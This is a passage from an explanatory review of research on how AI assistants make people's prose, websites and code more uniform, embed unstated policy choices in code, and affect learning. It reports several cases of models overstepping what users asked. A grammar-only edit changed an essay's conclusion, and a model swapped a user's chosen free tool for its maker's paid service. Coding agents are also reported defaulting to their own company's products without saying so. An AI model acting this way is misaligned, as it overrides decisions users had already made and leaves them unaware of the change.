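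With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, both in what they wrote about, such as which foods they named, and in how they wrote. Some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The Americans also gained more efficiency from the suggestions, presumably because they had to correct them less. The prompt "What is your favorite food and why?" doesn't specify a reader, and the model seems to have defaulted to a Western one. The groups were small, with 24 Indian participants writing alone and 36 with AI, and autocomplete doesn't let writers tell the model who they are or whom they are writing for.

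*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) looked for a similar drift in research papers. The study trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from an abstract, choosing among eight groups that included American and British English. One classifier scored an F1 of 0.726 on abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 0.637 on those from 2016 to 2022, and 0.620 on those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Native-language traits had faded most before ChatGPT, in the years when machine translation became fluent, although other changes in the field may have contributed.

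When Utami and Sasano had models rewrite the abstracts, the scores fell much further, by 0.15 to 0.35. The classifier recognized 56% of the oldest British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. It also mislabeled many more authors as American. Of the old abstracts it called American, 60% were American before rewriting and only about a third were afterwards. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit, since real authors don't run every sentence through one model.

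However, the style that writing is converging on may not be simply American. European authors used to write "a" and "the" more often than East Asian authors, and after 2023 their rate fell toward the East Asian one. That looks more like the models' own style than a national habit. Abstracts by Chinese authors also stayed about as easy to identify as before. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, but they have no direct evidence.

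### When the assistant changes what the writer meant

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether writers who use AI keep their own argument, even though they may lose some of their style. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, or none, and the researchers treated the other 27 as heavy users.

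The share of essays that stayed neutral on the question was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than in the group without AI. This increase is relative, so if 20 of every 100 unassisted essays had been neutral, about 34 of every 100 essays by heavy users would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers were with theirs.

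The comparison is weakened because participants chose how heavily to use the model, even though access to it was assigned at random. Someone without a firm opinion about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. A language model, GPT-4o, also judged which essays were neutral.

The second part of the research avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's revision. Three models revised the same first drafts using the same comments, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar. The students made small changes that moved their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes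 that moved all the essays in much the same direction.

This happened even under the minimal-edit instruction, where the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any type of word by less than 5%. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A model asked to edit for grammar dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the country is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The student doubted whether the cars were worth having, but the edited version treats them as a good idea that needs better execution.

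The result on grammar edits bears most directly on ownership. When someone asks for an essay without naming a position, the model has to choose one, but a writer who asks for a grammar check on a finished essay has already made that choice and nearly all the others. If the assistant then changes her conclusion, it overrides her decision. She is also less likely to notice, because she has no reason to reread her argument after a grammar check. She still answers for the essay, and her readers will take the new conclusion as hers.

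However, the models received the expert's comments along with the instruction to correct only grammar. Some of those comments concerned claims and evidence, so a model that changed a claim may have been acting on them. The comments can't explain everything, since the models' shift toward emotional language was larger when they revised without any comments. A cleaner test would give the models only the essay and the grammar instruction.

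Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that rewriting preserves the content. They compared embeddings of their original and rewritten texts and found that 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Both findings can be true, because similarity scores don't reliably detect small changes in wording that have large consequences. A rewritten essay can keep the original's topic, examples and most of its points, and so score very high, even if losing a "perhaps" changes its conclusion.

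Such changes matter more when other people act on the text. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13. The study's abstract describes the gap as a full point, which these averages do not support. The AI reviews commented less on clarity and more than twice as often on reproducibility. Each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, so differences between papers cannot explain these results, but reviewers who let a model write for them may differ from those who don't.

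Writers may not object to the changes, or even notice them. Adam Green, one of Moon's co-authors, told Design Observer (2026) that students who let a model write their life stories come to accept the result as truly theirs. The heavy users in the happiness experiment did notice that their voice was missing, but if Green is right, other writers come to feel that the model's version of events is their own, so we can't tell from their sense of ownership whether the meaning has shifted.

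### When conventional prose is what the writer needs

A restaurant's allergy notice should read like every other allergy notice, because a distinctive voice would slow down a guest who is checking for nuts. The same is true of much everyday writing, including most requests for leave. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn against the narrowing of language, but they acknowledge that AI can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone, particularly in formal or high-stakes situations.

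A conventional style can also protect the writer. A researcher whose first language is Korean may be glad that reviewers can no longer guess this from her abstract. An employer might likewise be unable to infer her politics with a classifier. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker personal signals make surveillance and discrimination harder, but also make it harder for psychologists to study personality or detect depression from text.

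This argument applies better to style than to meaning, because few people who ask for standard phrasing are also asking for a standard opinion. It also depends on the assumption that the writer would have chosen convention for this particular text. The restaurateur wants conventional wording in the allergy notice but probably not in the story of her family. An assistant that treats both the same way has made a choice for her in one of them.

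### Having the ideas before using AI

If models supply similar ideas, a natural remedy is for writers to settle their ideas before using the assistant. An experiment in Jo and Raghavan's *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) comes close to testing this. All 200 participants had up to five minutes to plan a short story without AI. Half could then use GPT-5 mini while writing, and 91% of that group asked it for at least one complete draft.

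The drafts were very similar, and some began with "I woke up". People then edited them, added their own preferences and asked for changes, which restored much of the variety, but the finished AI-assisted stories were still more alike than the unassisted ones on most embedding-based measures. A few minutes of prior planning was therefore not enough to protect variety. The experiment can't show how much the planning helped, because no group planned with AI.

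In their second study, Li and colleagues had people handle one kind of stage in the writing process while GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. When a person wrote the plan, the stories were more diverse than those written entirely by the model, even after the model had drafted and revised them. Readers still found these stories about as creative as the all-AI ones. When people did the revising, diversity also rose, but creativity ratings fell. Having a person write the draft from a model's plan, or review the model's draft, made much less difference.

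These results are consistent because the studies used different baselines. Li and colleagues found that human planning helped compared with no human involvement, while Jo and Raghavan found that planning followed by AI use still had less variety than writing without AI. For the restaurateur, this suggests writing down what is particular to her family before she opens the assistant, then checking that those details are still there at the end.

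Incentives also affect how varied people's writing is. Jo and Raghavan promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. In a second experiment, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a camera, and those using AI produced more varied pitches when the bonus was for originality. The short stories showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. In both tasks, AI users offered the originality bonus still produced less varied texts than people writing alone, and their technical quality was a little lower. They still used the assistant but kept less of its text word for word. Spending more time on prompts helped little. Participants with more experience of AI tended to rely on it more heavily, and their texts were more alike.

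### Using more than one assistant

A writer could also consult several assistants, in the hope that their suggestions will differ. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people each write an argumentative and a creative essay. Some worked alone, some with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some with both. The assistants gave comments of up to 50 words rather than whole drafts. When there were two, each had its own role. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence.

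The study extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was small but statistically significant (p = .033). The difference between one assistant and two was not significant (p = .065), so the lower similarity with two may be due to chance. Essay quality, on a five-point scale, was 0.33 points higher with one assistant than with none, and 0.23 points higher with two than with none.

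If the benefit is real, its cause is unclear, because the second assistant differed from the first in both model and role. Different models often produce the same ideas, so the roles seem the more likely explanation, and a user could get both roles from a single model by asking it first for objections and then for comments on structure. More writers also felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants. One participant wrote that suggestions from both sides left them "less focused and less sure about my direction".

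## What AI assistance does to the variety of websites and code

A restaurant owner who asks an AI assistant for a website gets a layout, typefaces, pictures, text and a good deal of code all at once, and she judges nearly all of it by looking at the finished page. She has more defaults to accept than a writer who asks for a paragraph, and fewer chances to notice them, since the writer can read every word.

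### Seventy-three sites for seventy-three businesses

The most detailed evidence on websites comes from Boussioux and colleagues' study of a graded assignment in a University of Washington graduate course. Each student picked a different real business, such as a taco truck, a wedding photographer or a Saudi industrial contractor. They built a promotional site for it and showed the site to someone at the business and to a possible customer. The assignment strongly recommended Lovable but allowed other tools, and its rubric rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics".

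The researchers compared the home pages of 73 businesses of 31 kinds. Because some kinds were more common than others, the effective diversity of the businesses was 21.6 kinds. The effective diversity of the designs, calculated from similarity scores between pages, was about 12 (95% interval 9.1 to 15.0).

These two numbers are only loosely comparable, because the count of businesses treats any two kinds as wholly different, while the count of designs allows for partial resemblance. The researchers got an effective diversity of 6 to 8 when they sorted the designs into groups too, and 24.2 when they used only the part of each page visible before scrolling. Scores from different crops aren't on the same scale, but the pattern suggests that much of the sameness is further down the page, where few owners look closely.

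One way of grouping the pages put 64 of the 73 into six styles. The largest, a banner above a grid of identical cards, covered 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit card rewards. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its style. The six styles are a convenient description, since other reasonable grouping settings gave anywhere from three to twelve.

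Many of the sites shared typefaces and colours. Of the 72 sites that the researchers could load, 36 used one of two decorative serifs, Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond, for headings, and 36 used the sans serif Inter for body text. Of the 54 sites with a vivid accent colour, 28 used a warm or earthy one, so a restaurant site with a terracotta accent would not have been unusual. Some students departed from the common styles. The most distinctive site had an average similarity of 4 to the others, compared with 36 for the most generic site and 22.8 for the average pair.

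The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the similarity AI caused. Small-business sites resemble one another however people build them, and Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research that found websites grew more alike after 2007, partly because developers shared the same libraries. The students also shared an instructor, a set of examples and a rubric, and some of them apparently pasted the assignment's text into their prompts. The similarity scores are uncalibrated, and a second image model's results only moderately matched the first's on which sites stood out. The study does show that different briefs and an explicit reward for originality were not enough to keep the sites from resembling one another.

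### What the students typed and what they checked

To see how defaults ended up in students' work, Boussioux and colleagues analysed nine recorded building sessions, totalling about eight hours, in which students thought aloud. In eight stretches with usable speech, the students voiced 38 intentions and typed 27 of them into the prompt. One they left out was "do not use any AI-generated images". The sample is small, and nobody knows how many wishes clients forget to pass on to human designers, so the result is only an illustration of the loss.

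Users' prompts also became less substantial as a session went on. Users always asked for something to be built in their opening prompt, but did so in only 11% of later ones. In more than half of the later prompts, they asked for a change of degree, such as a more "professional", "modern" or "inviting" page. These requests leave the page's structure unchanged. Since hardly anyone asks for a less inviting site, they also move many users' sites in the same direction.

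The recordings contain 440 spoken judgements of what the AI had produced. Students judged whether something worked 185 times, how it looked 154 times and whether it suited the business 64 times. They mentioned originality 15 times, or 3.4% of the total. After 14 of the 54 prompts, they gave no verdict. Of the 92 problems they pointed out, 34 never received a favourable remark afterwards, which suggests that many went unfixed, though students may have fixed some of them without commenting.

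The students did care about originality. In their essays about the assignment, 48 of 78 discussed originality or the generic look of AI output, and one who worked for a barbershop had "intentionally avoided flashy colors and generic AI visuals". They seem to have valued originality in general without applying it to their own pages. When that happens, a default stays because nobody objects to it, which is weaker than approving it.

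The sessions come from nine people, two of whom hardly used the platform's chat. A model did the first round of coding, and the researchers had not finished checking it by hand. Thin instructions and quick acceptance occurred in the same class as the similar sites, but the study did not vary either one to test whether it affected the sites.

### Authored ignorance

The students rated who had led the work on a scale from 0 (the AI) to 100 (themselves), and their average rating was 67. These ratings showed no detectable link with how distinctive the sites were (r = 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.32). Satisfaction with the AI (r = 0.00) and the perceived quality of the site (r = 0.13) also showed no detectable link with distinctiveness.

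Boussioux and colleagues call this condition "authored ignorance". A person feels like the author of a design but cannot tell from it how generic it is. The restaurateur could know every page of her site without knowing that a barber and two IT firms have the same one.

The survey supports this idea only indirectly, because it covered control, satisfaction and quality but not how original the students thought their sites were. They might have judged that fairly well. The argument is stronger than the survey, since a site is distinctive only in comparison with others. But Boussioux and colleagues go too far when they write that only the platform can see the other designs, because published websites are public. The restaurateur could look at the sites of the ten nearest restaurants in an afternoon. Those are the sites her guests will compare hers with, and it matters little to her if hers resembles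 an accountant's site in another country.

Her guests are unlikely to do this for her. In 65 written accounts of feedback, owners asked for accurate content, such as opening hours at the top of the page, and customers reported faults, such as a shopping cart they couldn't edit. Nobody asked for a site that looked less like other sites. Some businesses liked what they were shown enough to adopt it, and a pizza restaurant's owner shared the student's work as its official website.

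### Where a site becomes generic

*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) describes the stages of building a site this way, based on 63 articles, posts and papers and the researchers' own trials of six tools. A person chooses a tool and describes what she wants, the model writes the code, the platform shows the result, and she asks for changes until she is ready to publish. Shin and colleagues place the main risk in the first description and the requests for changes.

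The model has to turn the mood in the user's first description into a layout, a palette and a set of pages. When the request was too short, only one of the six tools, Replit, asked for more detail, and the others went ahead. By the time the user asks for changes, she is reacting to a page that looks finished, and she is more likely to want a bigger heading than a different idea of the site. Once the page works, she also has good reason to avoid bolder changes, since people in the sources described assistants that undid their own fixes or took several times longer than expected. The recorded sessions fit this account. Most of the substance was in the opening prompts, and users mainly made adjustments later.

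Shin and colleagues give the example of a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a sparse, minimalist layout and explained it as a Japanese preference, although Japanese websites tend to be dense with information. A user who read that explanation would have been worse off than one who read nothing, because it presented a common default as a choice made for her customers. The researchers suggest that a tool designing for a café in São Paulo should show several contrasting local styles before it writes any code.

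The same process can weaken a company's house style. A product manager builds a page with AI, the engineers have no time to rework it to match the company's design, and the generic version goes live. Shin and colleagues' account is conceptual. They don't report how often this happens, and they didn't measure the similarity of the resulting sites or the effect of the pauses they recommend.

### Languages and libraries

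A user can see a layout, but she has to read the code to see other choices, such as the programming language and the libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that a program relies on. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight models made these choices when the prompt left them open.

In one test, the researchers asked models for the initial code of five projects that need speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform that must react quickly. Python is easy to write but slow for such work, so programmers usually prefer languages such as C++ or Rust. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. In another test, the models wrote Python for 525 smaller tasks. They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did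 not use it. A reference solution is only one good way to do a task, so not every extra import was a mistake. But each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all 525 tasks, out of the thousands that Python programmers use.

When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages or libraries for a project, the rankings only weakly matched what the models used in their code. Asking an assistant what it recommends is therefore an unreliable way to find out what it will use.

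These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones have changed in at least one respect. Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarking to makers of developer tools, runs coding agents on small sample projects with requests such as "add caching" that name no product. Its *What Fable Actually Chooses* covers 761 choices by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 20 categories. Fable chose GitHub Actions all 55 times it picked a service for testing and releasing code, and Stripe all 21 times it picked a payment service. But its most common choice overall was to use no outside product and write the feature from scratch, which it did 21.4% of the time, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. For caching, which means storing recent results so that a program need not fetch them again, Fable wrote its own code 57% of the time and Sonnet never did.

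Such a default can arise when an agent can finish the job alone only by avoiding an option that requires the user. Fable explained that it had written its own login system because the usual service "needs an account and API keys only you can create". About a third of its home-made features came with a note naming a product that could replace them later, so a user who reads the note and knows what the product is can see that there was a choice.

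### Services, suppliers and structure

Choosing a service also means choosing a company to pay and depend on. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) counted the providers in code that seven models wrote for 30 kinds of application. The median Gini index was 0.80, where 0 means every provider appears equally often and the index approaches 1 when a single provider accounts for every use. For speech recognition, more than 78.7% of the programs used Google's services.

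They also found models replacing a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to fix a program built on Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. Because the user had already made that choice, the case resembles the grammar check that changes an essay's conclusion. The models in this study are also old, so it shows that such replacements have happened but is weak evidence of how often they happen now.

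Newer agents still favour their makers' products in some tests. *The Quiet Bundling*, a report in the newsletter Free Systems, covers 750 runs in which agents wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. Amplifying reports that OpenAI's Dots default to OpenAI's platform when building apps. The user ends up with the same supplier whatever the reason for these choices. They don't require a commercial motive, because a company's documentation is easy for its own model to learn well, and using the company's platform requires no new account.

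Using a different assistant changes some of these choices. In Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, the most common choice was the same for both agents in 7 of 12 categories, and in 6 of those 7 it was to write custom code. Two Claude models of the same generation agreed more often on whether to use an outside product (95% of the time) than on which one (80%), much as the models' prose varies less in its broad ideas than in its details.

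The language of a request can also affect which products a model chooses. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two Chinese models and one of Anthropic's 60 questions about developer tools. Western products made up about 96% of the first choices in English, and the answers changed in Chinese. This change may help developers who write in Chinese, since they may well need services that work in China, but it may be wrong for one who works in Berlin.

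Models also have defaults for a program's overall structure. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports three trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a full list of features and no guidance about structure. The model built a working system each time, but with a flat design in which every part shares one store of data. These trials scored 3.00 out of 10 for following the intended architecture, compared with 7.67 when the prompt described it. The low score is unsurprising because the model had not been told about the intended design, and a flat structure may suit a small restaurant well. It becomes a problem if the owner opens four more branches and wants to keep their records separate.

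In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that almost nobody reviews such decisions as architecture, because an agent makes them in seconds while doing something else. According to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026), they also showed that changing only the wording of a prompt can produce a differently structured system for the same task. The user may therefore make a structural decision through her choice of words without knowing it. It is also unclear how often agents tell her about these decisions. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether agents disclose the libraries they add.

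### Policy choices hidden in code

Some technical details determine what people are allowed to do. A restaurant owner would expect to be consulted about who may read the guest list, but in software, that access can depend on whether a database query includes a single condition.

| Detail in the code | What it decides for the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Number of failed logins before a pause | How long a stranger can guess at a guest's password, and how soon a forgetful guest gets locked out |
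| Role check on the booking list | Whether a temporary waiter can read every guest's phone number |
| Filter on a database query | Whether another restaurant on the same system can see her guests |
| Schedule for deleting records | How long she keeps the details of somebody who came once |
| Rule for saving chat messages | Which remarks to a booking assistant become permanent notes |

Leaving one of these out still sets a policy. A site with no limit on failed logins allows unlimited password guesses, and a site with no deletion schedule keeps everything.

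In *Context Before Code*, Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe how a small team used AI to build two systems for real use. One let organisations run separate projects, each with its own documents and assistant. The other answered questions from academic documents that only some users were allowed to see. The generated code was useful for routine parts, but it usually lacked rules to keep projects apart, checks on users' roles and a way to run slow tasks in the background unless the developers explicitly asked for them. Early versions of the first system left the project filter out of database queries, so one project could have read another's data.

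The team also had to decide for itself when something said in conversation should enter the assistant's lasting memory. A model could write the code that stores a memory, but the rule for when to store one depended on what the organisations wanted remembered.

This is one experienced team's retrospective account, and it doesn't count how often each omission occurred. It describes both rules that the prompts never mentioned and rules that the model was given but didn't follow, without separating the two. The distinction matters because a user can fix the first problem by saying more in the prompt, but can fix the second only by checking the output.

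In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) report similar results from a more controlled test. The two agents built the same web application in 12 sessions, from prompts that described the features in detail but left most security choices open. The testers then attacked the resulting applications with 33 fixed tests. None of the applications limited repeated logins or added the standard headers that tell a browser to block certain attacks, and only three rejected the password "a". But all of them avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts, so the agents did add some protections that nobody had requested.

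Automated source code scanners found no faults in any of the 12 sessions. Scanners look for faulty lines of code, so they miss rules that were never written. The restaurateur could pay for such a scan, receive a clean report and still have a site that lets anyone guess passwords without limit.

This doesn't mean the agents should have added every rule silently. A limit of five attempts is also a decision about her guests, some of whom are 80 and can't remember their passwords. The test also can't give general rates, because it covered only 12 sessions and two kinds of project. But an owner can't answer a question she never hears about, and her guests, who bear much of the risk, never see the prompt.

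### Uniform code and shared faults

One reply is that code should be uniform. There is little reason to want an original way to store passwords, for example. Twist and colleagues accept that familiar libraries speed up early work and help programs fit together. If the restaurateur hires a developer next year, that person will probably know Stripe but won't know a payment system the model invented for her.

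The security test supports this argument, because shared defaults that experts had tested were safer than code the agents wrote afresh. On FastAPI, a Python framework that handles many security details automatically, the agents met 92% to 96% of the stated security requirements. On Next.js, which leaves more to the programmer, they averaged 73% to 75%, and two of Claude's three versions accepted an uploaded program file where the prompt allowed only data files. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to FastAPI's built-in protections.

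Websites that all use the same payment service can still each have inconsistent code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that when several developers each use AI independently, their shared codebase diverges in naming, structure and architecture. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), adds that agents copy the patterns they find in a project, including the bad ones.

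The evidence on whether AI-written code is harder to maintain is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites one study in which agents' code decayed faster than people's over long tasks, and another that found no change in the number of structural warning signs after Java projects adopted agents. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources and found that most of the comparable ones reported long-term maintenance costs. They rated that evidence as weak because some sources reported the opposite.

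The main danger of uniformity is that many systems can fail together. Suppose 1,000 sites need a certain kind of library, and ten equally good ones exist, each with a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a given year. If all the sites use the same library, they have a 1% chance of all failing at once. If they divide evenly among the ten, the chance that at least one group of 100 fails is nearly 10%, but the chance that all 1,000 fail is practically zero. Each owner faces the same 1% risk either way. The harm from uniformity falls on those who depend on many sites at once, such as customers, banks and hospitals, so an individual owner has little reason to choose a less common library.

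One such failure occurred on March 31, 2026, when an attacker took over an account belonging to the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with roughly 83 million downloads a week, and published two versions containing a program for controlling victims' computers remotely. Ong and Vikati mention the attack as a reason to care how many outside packages an agent installs. AI didn't make axios popular, and the library's popularity also helped expose the attack, since a security company flagged the bad versions within six minutes.

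That kind of rescue depends on the fault having a common source. The maintainers of a flawed library can publish a correction that reaches every site that updates. When an agent writes a feature from scratch, similar flaws can appear in thousands of separate programs with no maintainer in common. In two of its six sessions, Codex wrote its own code for the tokens that keep a user logged in, and the Python version had two weaknesses that standard libraries guard against. The growing habit of building features instead of installing them therefore reduces the risk of a hijacked package but increases the risk of shared mistakes that each owner has to find alone, such as the missing login limit in all 12 sessions.

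Uniformity helps the restaurateur in the parts of her site where guests want no surprises, such as the checkout, the menu button and password storage. It may also help with the look at first. Boussioux and colleagues cite studies of product design in which people preferred typical designs on first sight and unusual ones after repeated exposure, so a conventional page may suit tourists better than regulars. Uniformity hurts her when the page is supposed to set her apart from the bistro across the street, or when a default signs her up to a supplier she would not have picked. It does the most harm in the rules about guests. A café that takes only first names and a restaurant that records allergies should not keep their data for the same length of time, but if neither owner mentions it, both may get code that never deletes anything.

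## Whether people lose skill when an assistant makes the choices

Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because an assistant exercises it instead. A restaurant owner who has never had to decide how long to keep guests' details is unlikely to notice that her website keeps them forever. If an assistant always makes such decisions for her, she may never learn to notice.

Suppose the restaurateur has laid out her own printed menus for twenty years and then hands the job to an assistant. If she later can't tell why a page looks crowded, she has lost a skill. Her daughter, who takes over the menus with the assistant already in place, may never learn it. Neither woman can set metal type by hand, but that doesn't matter because printing a menu no longer requires it.

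Researchers can show that people lost a skill only by testing people who had it before they used AI. To show that beginners failed to learn it, they have to compare those who used AI with those who didn't on a later test without AI. Neither test can show whether the work still requires the skill. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they worked with AI, they read less documentation, learned fewer new languages or learned them less deeply, and broke problems into parts less often. The researchers don't know whether breaking problems into parts matters to someone who directs a model.

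### Choosing as practice

Suppose the daughter picks a small, elegant typeface for the menu and then sees an elderly guest hold it at arm's length. She learns something about type because she made the choice, remembers the alternatives and can see the result. If an assistant picked the typeface, she may see the same reaction but has no decision of her own to connect it with, and if the assistant picked well, she sees no problem to learn from.

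Professional training often relies on this kind of practice. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it. According to the paper, the junior learns by constructing the argument, and reading a finished draft cannot replace that work.

In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, questions about which library or syntax to use had disappeared because AI answered them. Questions about business rules and architecture still went to senior colleagues. This is unusually direct evidence that an assistant takes some choices away from learners, but interviews can't show whether the developers now choose libraries less well.

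An assistant can also make practice more productive. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model a student who divides effort between reading about a topic and writing an essay on it, both of which build knowledge. In the model, a student who uses AI as a tutor learns more from the same amount of reading. If AI writes the essay, the student's effort no longer improves it, so the student works less at both activities and learns less. The overall effect depends on which use dominates.

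### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. The others had only web search and the instructions. Everyone was told to finish two tasks as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

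The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). The paper calls this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the median AI user ran into one, so the group without AI probably got more practice at fixing errors.

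Scores differed widely with how people used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
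| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two top scorers began much like the people who delegated everything, and differed mainly in asking about the code afterwards. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so more curious or able programmers may have asked more questions. Typing the model's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, so effort alone doesn't seem to help.

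Shen and Tamkin's result shows that the AI users understood the library less well. That would probably make them worse at judging a model's choices, but the experiment didn't measure it. The quiz also didn't test whether people could pick the right way to write something. Shen and Tamkin count that skill as part of code writing, which they left out so that small syntax mistakes would not affect the scores.

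*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds evidence from 55 participants on when the loss occurs. Those with AI scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for those without, but remembered less of the content at the end of the session. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. They also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, while the others spent 24, which may explain part of the difference.

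### Answers and hints in mathematics

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial included about fifty classrooms, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some students practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used only their books and notes. According to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, a third group used a tutoring version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

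During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as them. The tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the tutor group's large improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

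*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Its three experiments had 1,222 participants and covered fractions and reading comprehension. In the second, people worked through a set of fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

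The harm was concentrated in the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, more than the group that never had one. This suggests that the groups differed in more than their use of AI.

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the result may reflect participants' willingness to try more than their skill. They had just lost a tool without warning, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. A fraction problem also has one right answer, unlike an open choice. Neither of these studies tested whether people become worse at deciding what they want.

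### When AI improved learning

The main contrary result comes from Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 undergraduates. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that gain was less certain (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain.

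Most AI users in this experiment asked for explanations. Only 9%, probably fewer than ten students, used AI purely to do the work. Their first essays received much higher ratings than those of students without AI, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote another essay alone a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in test scores, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of the AI systems in this literature were customized for teaching, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. In six further comparisons, researchers randomly selected some learners to steer away from taking answers, for example by prompting the AI to withhold them. Those learners later scored higher on tests in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. These randomized comparisons are better evidence than comparisons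 between people who chose how to use AI.

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement with Shen and Tamkin. Their programmers were supposed to finish quickly, while the undergraduates knew their main task was to learn. The undergraduates' pay also depended partly on how well they did, and they spent the same time on the topic with or without AI. Outside an experiment, people can use the time AI saves for something else, and Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use will raise learning overall.

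### Chess moves as choices

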